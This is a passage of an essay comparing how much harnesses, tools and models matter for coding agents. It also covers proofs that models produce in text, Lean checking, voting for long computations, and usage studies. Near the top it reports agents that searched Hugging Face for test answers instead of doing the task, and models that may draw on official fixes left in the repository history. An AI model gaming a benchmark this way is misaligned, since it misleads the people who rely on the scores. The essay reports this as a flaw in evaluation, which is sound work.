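Blocking the web does not always keep answers from a model. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their test projects still contained later changes to the code, including the official repairs. They compared eight models before and after removing this history, and no model's score rose. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell the most, by 8.0 points. These were single runs, so part of that drop may be chance. Still, the Claude models' restraint on the web does not guarantee that they ignore answers already in the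 folder.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of agents, found that some searched for the test on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, instead of doing the task.

When a user's bug already has a published fix, a good agent should fetch it. But a test that allows this overstates how much web access would help with a bug nobody has fixed. Such a test can also reverse a comparison between models, because the one that looks up more answers may score higher.

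### Private tasks

A model may also have seen public repairs during training, in which case blocking network access would not help. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) avoided most of this problem with 80 tasks. Of these, 61 came from a company's private code, and 19 were programming contest problems published after the main models' training data ended. The study ran each of two models twice in its developer's harness and twice in deepagents, a general-purpose harness.

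| Model | Own company's harness | deepagents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% |

The better harness may depend on the task as well as the model, a possibility the averages obscure. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.0 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in deepagents on the private code, but 23.7 points higher on the contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this difference only after seeing the results, and there were few contest problems, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

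Two other models had only one run each in deepagents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 44.9%, and DeepSeek V3.2, which missed some tasks, scored 19.7%. The four models' scores in deepagents spanned about 35 points, while switching harnesses changed either main model's score by little more than one point.

### Comparing the two kinds of gap

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) compares the effects of harness and model more directly. Twelve models in the OpenClaw harness scored between 4.3% and 21.1%, a gap of 16.8 points. GPT-5.5's score varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.7's by 7.2 points across three.

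Part of the difference comes from comparing more models than harnesses. The gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to be larger among twelve scores than among five or three. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap among twelve harnesses would be about 7 points for GPT-5.5 and 14 for Claude. Models still mattered more than harnesses on this test, but only slightly more for Claude. Liu and Han also point out that most of these results come from single runs.

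*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) combined results from many tests in one statistical analysis that adjusted for how difficult each test was. The range across models was 5.2 times as large as the range across harnesses.

By contrast, Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the harness and changing the model had effects of similar size. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the harness moved the pass rate by up to 8 points, and changing the model moved it by 4 to 10. The two models were about equally good, so switching between them could gain little. When two models are similar, a better harness may well help as much as switching models, but the comparison would be different if one model were much stronger.

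### When the context window is small

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a much larger effect by limiting how much text the model could take in. In the plain version of the harness, every search result and error message stayed in the conversation, and the run stopped when the window was full, even if the repair was unfinished. The managed version worked differently:

1. Once the conversation filled about half the window, the software shortened older tool results to their beginnings and ends. The four newest stayed complete.
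2. If the model repeated a failing command or kept rereading files without editing anything, the software pointed this out and told it to try something else.
3. It also corrected or blocked a few predictable mistakes in commands.

Lewis tested both versions with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Context window (tokens) | Solved, plain version | Solved, managed version |
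|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest window, the managed version also helped three other models. Devstral improved the most, from 22 solved tasks to 53, which is too large a gain to be ordinary variation between runs.

Much of the improvement probably came from letting the model keep working. The managed version took about twice as many steps in total, because the plain version often ran out of room. Lewis did not test the three changes separately, so the value of the reminders is unknown.

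The benefit disappeared when the window was large, and enlarging the window from 20,480 to 262,144 tokens helped the plain version more than any amount of management did. The best current models have windows of about a million tokens, so they rarely face this problem on short repairs. It matters more for smaller models on ordinary computers, which Bhargava had in mind when asking whether a better harness could make such a model good enough.

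### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

*Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, November 2026) uses results from the software company Ramp, which ran 13 models both in their own harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. Models that scored higher on a general index of ability tended to lose less performance in the generic harness.

| Model | Ability index | Own harness | Generic harness |
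|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% |

The table shows only the six models with the largest and smallest losses, so it makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Across all 13 models, ability accounted for about 30% of the variation in losses. If there were no real relationship, a pattern at least this strong would appear about 5% of the time (p = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same ability score, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other lost 0.8.

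Training may explain some of this better than ability does. The two Claude models lost almost nothing or gained, while the two GPT-6 models lost the most, so the losses may depend on how closely a company trains its models to fit its own harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another.

*Harness-Bench* supports the idea that ability matters. Among its ten models, those with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). The correlation was still −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B, which did very badly in Goose.

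But *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, has a counterexample. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score in Claude Code, 92.3%, but scored 69.8% in OpenAI's harness, Codex. That was lower than GLM-5.1, which scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses tested. Strong models may do well with a plain command line and still do badly with elaborate tools designed for another company's model.

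The way a harness helps may also change as models get stronger. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka quote a study that tested the parts of a harness separately. It found that planning features made weaker models more accurate but mainly made stronger ones cheaper to run.

### Harnesses and cost

Changing the harness often affects cost more than accuracy. In Liu and Han's tests with GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the number of tasks solved. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

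Because the whole conversation goes back to the model at every step, long runs get expensive quickly. Suppose the instructions and tool descriptions take p tokens and each step adds g tokens to the conversation. Over k steps, the model then receives about

kp + g × k(k − 1)/2

tokens of input. The second part grows with the square of the number of steps, so a harness with short instructions can still use more tokens if the model takes more steps in it.

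This happened with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Code sends 16,581 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and mini-SWE-agent sends 829. But the model averaged 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. With the growth per step that Liu and Han measured, the formula gives about 8.7 million tokens for Claude Code and 10.3 million for mini-SWE-agent. The two harnesses cost almost the same per attempt.

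Most of this input is repeated text, which providers charge less for when they can reuse a stored copy. That discount can affect the cost more than anything else in the harness. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that, with the same model and provider, the same job cost $0.08 a run in a small harness called pi and $1.86 in Claude Code. Most of the difference came from how much of the input the provider could reuse.

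Stored text also makes costs easy to miscalculate. Arjmandi corrected the cost figures in an earlier version because the software had counted reused tokens incorrectly. In the corrected figures, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness, but 58 runs left no usage record, so the true ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3.

Vats and Golev's most dramatic result, that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, may have a similar problem. Their figures imply that the Qwen model used only about 750 tokens per step in Goose. That is hardly possible if the count includes the conversation, which is sent back to the model at each step. *Harness-Bench* measured the same two harnesses at 331,000 and 249,000 tokens per task, a ratio of 1.3.

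Spending more did not reliably improve results. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much to run in the Nanobot harness as in OpenClaw, but fully completed fewer tasks (24.8% compared with 31.0%).

### Every harness had a way to do the work

The largest effects in these studies mostly came from obstacles that stopped the model from working. The model couldn't deliver a usable patch, its response hit a limit, or its context window filled up before it had finished reading. Removing such an obstacle can matter more than switching to a much better model. Once a harness lets the model read and edit files reliably, further harness improvements usually change the score by a few points, while a stronger model can change it by tens of points.

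The comparison claim therefore holds when an agent's access doesn't work, but mostly fails when it does. Practitioners may believe the claim so firmly because building an agent for a company's own systems involves spending much of the time getting connections to work, and each repair can make a useless agent useful. People who compare finished products mostly see the smaller effects.

None of these results suggests that an agent can do without tools. Even mini-SWE-agent, the simplest harness here, provides a command line, and that one tool lets the model run computations, find information, check its work and take actions. A model with no tools and only a bug report from a private project would have to guess what was in the code before trying to fix it.

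## Proofs and long computations produced in text

A mathematics problem, unlike a bug report, usually includes all the information needed to solve it. The definitions are fixed, the question often fits in a paragraph, and the solution is itself text. If language models can do valuable work without tools in any field, they should be able to do so in mathematics. Long calculations are a harder test, because one mistake can make every later step wrong.

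### A gold-medal score without tools

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems over two days and requires a written proof of each. Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry solved four of the six in 2024, enough for a silver medal. The systems combined a language model with classic search methods, as The Decoder notes, so much of the work happened outside the model.

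A year later an experimental OpenAI model solved five problems. In an announcement quoted by Willison, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said the model worked under the same conditions as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours, the official problem statements and "no tools or internet". Three former medallists graded the proofs. The model got 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, and Scientific American reports that only 26 of the 630 contestants did better. A Google DeepMind system got the same score.

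Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result showed little about progress, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. That is a fair point, but a model that writes five correct olympiad proofs without tools is still a counterexample to the claim that models are useless without them, even if an earlier model could have done the same.

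### Open problems in 2026

By 2026 models were solving problems that, unlike contest problems, had no known solutions. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no added software for searching through proof strategies. The computer scientist Cal Newport, whom Marcus quotes in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, said that writing out long reasoning lets a model approximate memory. The proofs that a model can run any algorithm by producing text alone also use its output as memory.

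On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. The company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, published that month. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. So the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000.

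OpenAI hasn't described these results as work done without tools. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking and promises ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but doesn't state whether the model could run code, search the web or use a proof checker while it worked. The three-hour figure uses ChatGPT Pro only as a unit of computing effort. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single AI agent produced almost every result. "Agent" often implies tools, but companies use the word loosely.

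The next day, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected to this silence in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026). He asked whether the model had written each proof in one go, with the proof-checking language Lean used only afterwards, or had alternated between writing and checking in Lean. Alternating would mean that a deterministic tool had helped to find the proofs, rather than only checking proofs the model had found in text.

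The same question applies to Anthropic's best-known result of the season, a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. Anthropic posted it on 2 December, signed by its model Claude. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published that month by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. This account leaves open what the model had access to while it searched for the argument.

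Running code probably helps most in searching for a counterexample, because a program can try many candidates quickly. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results (21%). Most of the others prove or disprove a universal statement by a general argument, and testing cases one by one can suggest such an argument but cannot complete it.

At least one paper did depend on very recent information. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Those results were probably too recent to be in the training data, so the model must have proved them in the same run or received them through its prompt or a tool.

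The olympiad is still the best-documented case of proofs produced without tools. The 2026 results are far more impressive, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much the model did on its own.

### What a proof checker does

In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company as saying that its agents had a solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, and that another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

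The company followed the same order with a smaller set of results in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of tokens. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised the arguments in Lean. In both cases the argument came before its full formal version, though the models may still have run code or checked smaller pieces along the way.

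Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Checking a proof with it works roughly like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean, using exact definitions. Many of these come from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.
2. Someone, increasingly a model, writes the proof in Lean as well, filling in steps that a human reader would accept without comment.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or theorems it has already checked.
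4. If any step fails, Lean reports where, and the author has to repair it.

Suppose a proof establishes that a < b and then continues as if −a < −b. This is an error, because negating both sides reverses the inequality, giving −b < −a. A tired referee could miss it in a hundred-page manuscript, but Lean would reject the line every time, however convincing the surrounding prose sounds.

A mistake of this kind, a sign error, led OpenAI to withdraw three of its manuscripts the day after the release, Retraction Watch reported in October. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research mathematics. These 17 are about 2% of the manuscripts, but only four days had passed and many of them had had few readers, so the true share with errors is probably higher.

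Checking a correct proof in Lean gives other people a reason to rely on it without reading it, though the proof was already correct. This matters because a model's wrong proofs can look just like its right ones. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted ten research problems from a test called First Proof. It first thought its answer to problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after seeing the official commentary and other people's analysis.

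The more problems a model attempts, the more convincing but wrong proofs it is likely to produce. Suppose a model tries 4,000 problems, solves 372, and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 5% of the rest. Readers would then face 181 wrong proofs mixed in with the 372 correct ones, so about a third would be wrong. The 5% is invented, but any company that runs thousands of attempts needs some way to tell which proofs are correct.

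People can do this sorting. Former medallists graded the olympiad proofs, and outside mathematicians checked the unit-distance result and wrote a companion paper to explain it. But people cannot quickly do the same for 722 manuscripts. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised 300 main results from the remaining 719 manuscripts by 8 October. By November, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes formal proofs. OpenAI warned that results without such code might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

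Lean cannot check whether the theorem it verified is the intended one. For natural numbers, Lean computes 2 − 3 as 0, so a careless translation into Lean can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Still, a person has much less to read when checking only the statement. One of the October papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed, has no zeros in a certain region. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function. For the August results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The release also lists the axioms each proof uses, so a reader can see whether it assumes something it should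 prove.

A checked proof can also be nearly useless as an explanation. One of OpenAI's papers gives a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain problems. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the conjecture for years, complains that the paper relies on earlier work without discussing why it applies. Moshkovitz found it impossible to read without help from an AI model. Aaronson thought that almost no human had yet understood any of the 372 results. The certificate is enough to establish that the conjecture is true, but anyone who wants to reuse the ideas still has to work through the paper.

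### Small errors over many steps

If each step of a calculation is correct with probability p, and a mistake is never put right, the chance that all n steps are correct is

pⁿ.

The chance of producing a proof or computation without a mistake falls quickly as the number of steps grows. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake.

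| Accuracy of each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | practically 0 |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 35% |

The last column is the number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. A model would have to average no more than about one error per 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake. The models that Song and colleagues tested without an interpreter fell far short of that accuracy.

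A model that writes millions of tokens must make many mistakes, but it can still produce correct mathematics because most of those tokens are part of a search, where mistakes can be corrected. The model can try an idea, find a contradiction and go back. If it catches and corrects nine out of ten errors, an accuracy of 99.9% per step is effectively 99.99%. By the formula, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an uncorrected error then rises from 37% to 90%.

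In a finished proof, every step the theorem depends on has to hold, including any results taken from other proofs. The paper on equations with solutions in fractions depends on two other new papers being right. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the theorem would have about an 86% chance of being established. A proof checker is most valuable here because it can find an error without relying on the model to detect it.

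### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in text. The model is small and does not produce long reasoning text before it answers, but it made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The model never saw the whole task. An outer program split it into single moves:

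1. The program gave the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model wrote the next move and the position that would result.
3. The program discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.
4. It asked the same question again until one answer had three more votes than any other.
5. It put the winning position into the next prompt and started again.

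Voting works so well because random errors seldom win a race. If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the chance that the wrong answer is the first to lead by k votes is

(1 − p)ᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If the model is right 99.9% of the time and the program requires a lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong decision on any one move is about one in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of even one wrong decision is about 0.1%, whereas a single unchecked run would almost certainly fail. Even a model that was right only 90% of the time would have about a 99.7% chance of finishing if the program required a lead of nine votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks don't need a huge number of votes per step.

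Like the program in Lewandowski and colleagues' proof, the outer program was part of the harness and did none of the calculation. But it stored the position, determined where one step ended and the next began, and selected between conflicting answers. People had also supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to discover it, only apply it a million times. For a puzzle with an even number of disks, the strategy amounts to alternating between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

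The experiment therefore shows that long exact computation in text is possible. It is also fairly good evidence for a weaker version of what practitioners believe, because the small model became reliable only when dependable software managed its work. A stronger model working alone would have needed an error rate below one in a million to do as well.

Voting makes little practical sense for this puzzle. Each move needed at least three answers, so the run took more than three million calls to the model. A Python program of a few lines produces the same moves in seconds, and all the models that Song and colleagues tested could write one. Voting may be more useful for long tasks whose steps are easy for a model but hard to program, such as sorting a million customer complaints by topic.

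Unlike a proof checker, voting only compares the model's answers with each other, so it removes random slips but reinforces a shared misunderstanding. If the model misreads a rule in the same way 60% of the time, the wrong answer will usually win. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, and two correct proofs of the same theorem may share almost no sentences.

### How far mathematics carries over

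Mathematics suits a model without tools mainly because the problem statement contains all the state that the task needs. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the unit-distance problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. A person can type it in full, and the answer doesn't depend on an account balance or a server reply. Old training data also does little harm, because a theorem proved in 1900 is still true, while a software library may change every year.

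Even when writing proofs, a model without access to recent papers may not know whether a problem is still open, and may spend hours on one that somebody solved last month. Before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, two other mathematicians had been working on related problems for almost a year. A model given only the problem statement could not have known about their work.

Language models should also do well without tools on other tasks that are completely described and whose result is text, such as designing an algorithm or finding the contradictions in a contract pasted in full. Repairing the physiotherapy clinic's booking form was different because it depended on a reply from an outside service, which a model without tools would have had to guess, however good it was at mathematics.

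It is less clear whether the ability carries over. Marcus suggests that OpenAI's new system may owe its success to Lean and to artificial training data, in a field where a computer can check the answers, and may have no general ability. That is possible, since developers can train a model on proofs far more easily than on advice that nobody can score. But the olympiad model provides some evidence against it. The Decoder reported that the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek credited the same reinforcement learning system with the olympiad result, a near-win in a programming contest and a general computer-using agent.

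Most fields also lack a proof checker like Lean. If a model without tools writes a legal opinion, the reasoning may be as careful as in its proofs, but no program can confirm that each step follows. Someone who knows the law has to read the whole opinion and check whether the statutes it cites are still in force.

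## Field trials, usage records and reports from deployed agents

Most people use language models for everyday tasks like answering an email, understanding a report or helping a customer, and few use them to write proofs. A model is useful for everyday tasks if people do them better or faster with the model than without it. Researchers have tested this by giving a model to some people and not to others.

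### Trials of chat models

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it couldn't search the web, run code or open a file, so the earliest trials tested something close to a model without tools. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. In one, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals and let some of them use ChatGPT. Those participants had to type or paste in any information the model needed. Access to ChatGPT raised the quality of their writing by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time they took by about 0.83 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, that gain would move an average writer ahead of about two-thirds of the people working without ChatGPT.

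A study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, first released in 2023, followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers gained 30% to 34%, and the most experienced gained little. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the company introduced the assistant in stages rather than at random. The model also had more software support than ChatGPT did, because software kept it up to date by passing it the customer's messages as they arrived. It suggested replies, which the worker could send or ignore.

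Cruces and colleagues ran their own trial in Argentina in late 2025 with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They asked 1,174 adults to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a problem in a business, such as a café. Participants had to diagnose the problem and propose a solution, using a report with text, a table and a figure. A randomly chosen group could consult the model in a chat window. The researchers had already loaded the report into the chat, and the task required no other information, so the model did not need web search.

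The table gives average scores in standard deviations, where zero is the less educated group's average without the assistant. People in that group had completed less than half a degree.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Less education | 0 | 1.24 |
| More education | 0.55 | 1.38 |

The less educated people with the assistant scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the more educated people without it. Using the model probably helped more than the table suggests, because about 16% of the people offered it never used it during the task, and about 13% of those not offered it seem to have used an AI system against the rules.

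GPT-5-mini graded the answers and could have favoured text that another OpenAI model had helped to write. But two economics students also graded a tenth of the answers, without knowing who had used the assistant, and their grades agreed well with the model's.

Afterwards everyone answered questions about the task without the assistant. People who had been offered it did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. But Cruces and colleagues cite other experiments, including one by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which people who relied on a model instead of making an effort did worse once they no longer had it.

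Otis and colleagues gave business owners in Kenya an AI assistant for advice and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. The assistant helped owners who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly. One possible reason is that the model had to rely on what owners told it, without the complete report that comes with an invented café problem. Struggling owners may have described the wrong problem. The advice may also have been fine, but only the stronger businesses could carry it out.

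The writing trial and the Argentine trial refute the literal claim that a model without tools is useless. They don't test whether tools add more than a better model does, because they compare people with a chat model to people with no model. Neither had a third group using the same model with search or file access.

Some workplace trials have tested models with more access. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, describe a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025), who gave workers an AI system built into their email, meeting and writing software. Workers saved time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that the amount or mix of their work changed. The time saved can't be compared with the gain in Noy and Zhang's trial, because ordinary office work differs too much from a single writing task.

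Johnston and colleagues came closer to comparing tools in a study of two products from the AI search company Perplexity. They matched similar tasks in Search, which finds information, and Computer, which carries out work with much less supervision. They report that Computer did more of the work, reduced completion times and led people to attempt a wider range of tasks. Both products have tools, so the results are evidence for adding the ability to act to a system that can already find information. They provide little evidence about a model without tools for either.

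### What people ask models for

A trial tests a model on tasks that the trial's designers chose, and they may have picked ones that suit the model. Usage records are valuable because they cover the tasks people choose themselves.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which covers use up to mid-2025, reports that three-quarters of conversations were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. A United Nations University summary of the same research, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, puts guidance at about 29% and reports that information-seeking had grown from 14% to 24%. That leaves roughly 22% for writing, so guidance and writing together made up about half of all use.

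Most of that half probably needed no live data. Someone who wants a letter made kinder supplies the letter, and algebra tutoring, which counts as guidance, doesn't depend on today's news. Information-seeking is harder to divide, because a model can answer a question about the causes of the First World War from its weights but needs live data to answer one about tonight's train times.

The same three uses still led in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), although work with images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. The title refers to the finding that people at work are more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to produce something as people outside work. OpenAI counts editing, coding and analysis as "doing", and in many of these cases the model only writes text that the user then uses elsewhere, so the finding is not evidence that people want ChatGPT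 to take actions.

These figures cover accounts that individuals manage, including paid ones. They probably underrepresent business and technical use because they leave out company accounts and the agent Codex, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026).

Anthropic classifies what a conversation produces instead of what the user asked for. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which covers ordinary chats and Cowork, an agent product for general work, the most common results were:

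| Main result of the conversation | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Explanation | 17% |
| Document or report | 15% |
| Guidance | 11% |

Conversational answers and written documents each made up about a third of conversations, and code and other technical work about a sixth. Answers and documents can still need tools. Cowork can read a user's files, and a document about this month's sales needs this month's sales figures.

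The timing of requests gives a few clues about which ones depend on current state. People ask Claude for news most often around 7 a.m., for recipes around 6 p.m. and for advice about sleep around 5 a.m. A model can provide a recipe from old training data, but it needs current information to report the news. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Many tax questions depend partly on current information, since the general principles change slowly but the thresholds can change every year.

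### How often models call tools

Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, report that in the week before 11 June 2026, ChatGPT called at least one external tool in 21.9% of turns and Codex in 60.3%. A turn is roughly one user message and the response to it.

So ChatGPT answered nearly four-fifths of messages without calling a tool, even though it had search and code available. This is good evidence that people want plain text from a model, but it isn't a measure of how many messages needed a tool:

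- A reply can depend on a search from earlier in the conversation, because the earlier result is still in the context window. That reply counts as a turn without a tool.
- The model may have answered from memory when it should have searched.
- It may have called a tool that it didn't need. Guo and colleagues found that their image agents could solve over 90% of the problems they had solved with tools without them.

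The same cautions apply to the 39.7% of Codex turns without a tool call. Some of these are conversation, such as a question about a change Codex just made.

Counting turns gives a two-line question the same weight as a request to rewrite a program. Counting output tokens gives a very different picture:

| June 2026 | Individual accounts | Organisations | OpenAI's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
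| Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |

In organisations, about a sixth of users used Codex, and it produced nearly two-thirds of all output tokens. If everyone in the sample also used ChatGPT, the average Codex user got about ten times as many tokens from Codex as the average person got from ChatGPT. But an agent produces tokens at every step, including steps that don't contribute to the result, so ten times the tokens may provide much less than ten times the value. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* also acknowledges that a short response can be highly valuable and a long one may add little.

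Organisations' output shifted quickly from chat to agents. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied company accounts up to March 2026 and found that ChatGPT still produced the overwhelming majority of the output. The most common tasks were writing, communication and combining information from several sources. By June, Codex produced most of the output, but writing was still the most common use of ChatGPT. Companies therefore seem to have added agents more for new kinds of work than to replace chat. Nearly 75% of messages to agents involved coding or operating computer systems, which a chat window without tools does badly.

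*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. These records can cover models that OpenAI's and Anthropic's records leave out, including open-weight ones. But they exclude use of companies' own chat apps, and counting tokens gives the most weight to programs that call models at length, so the proportions shouldn't be averaged with shares of ChatGPT conversations.

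### What heavy use can show

Some usage data seems to support the practitioners' claim. OpenAI compares its typical business customers with "frontier firms", the 10% with the most output tokens per active user. Both groups have access to the same models, but by June 2026 frontier firms produced 8.3 times as many tokens per user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. Each week, 21% of active users at frontier firms used plugins, which can connect an agent to company data and let it act there, compared with 9% at typical firms. OpenAI argues that frontier firms stand out because they give agents context and tools.

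The argument is partly circular because OpenAI ranks firms by how many tokens they use, and agents with tools use many tokens. A firm that gives its staff agents will therefore tend to rank high whether or not the work is any better. Even at the frontier firms, about four in five active users didn't use plugins in a given week.

Johnston and colleagues reason that if adoption depended only on what a model can do, people with the same model would use it in much the same way wherever they worked. Use varies between workplaces, which suggests that access to files and systems matters, along with skills, management and review. That is reasonable, but it doesn't separate the effect of access from the effects of the other factors. OpenAI's staff also have no limits on how much they use the models, which would increase their use even if they had the same access to files and systems as everyone else.

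Anthropic's data allows a slightly better comparison, because the model can be held roughly fixed. Anthropic rates how much of the decision-making users leave to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork. Stronger models could explain some of that difference, since Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's larger type of model, far more often. Among conversations that used the smaller Sonnet, the difference was still 0.26 points. A chat that produced a blog post typically took 13 rounds of messages, while a Claude Code session that produced one typically had a single human prompt.

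Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model here. But the scale measures how much people delegate, not whether they liked the blog post. And people who already know exactly what they want may choose Claude Code more often.

The financial records also don't settle how useful the models are. In *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, Forlini (2026) points to Chatterji and colleagues' finding that companies with more revenue per employee did not use ChatGPT significantly more per person. This finding can't show whether using ChatGPT had an effect, because the revenue figures date from before the companies adopted it.

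Millions of people returning to a product is still some evidence that they find it useful, especially if they pay. This evidence is weaker than a trial because it has no comparison group. People may keep using a model that saves them no time or gives them wrong answers they never notice. Usage data also leaves out the people the practitioners have in mind, who tried a model without access to their files, found it useless and stopped using it.

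### Two models with the same tools at Funnel

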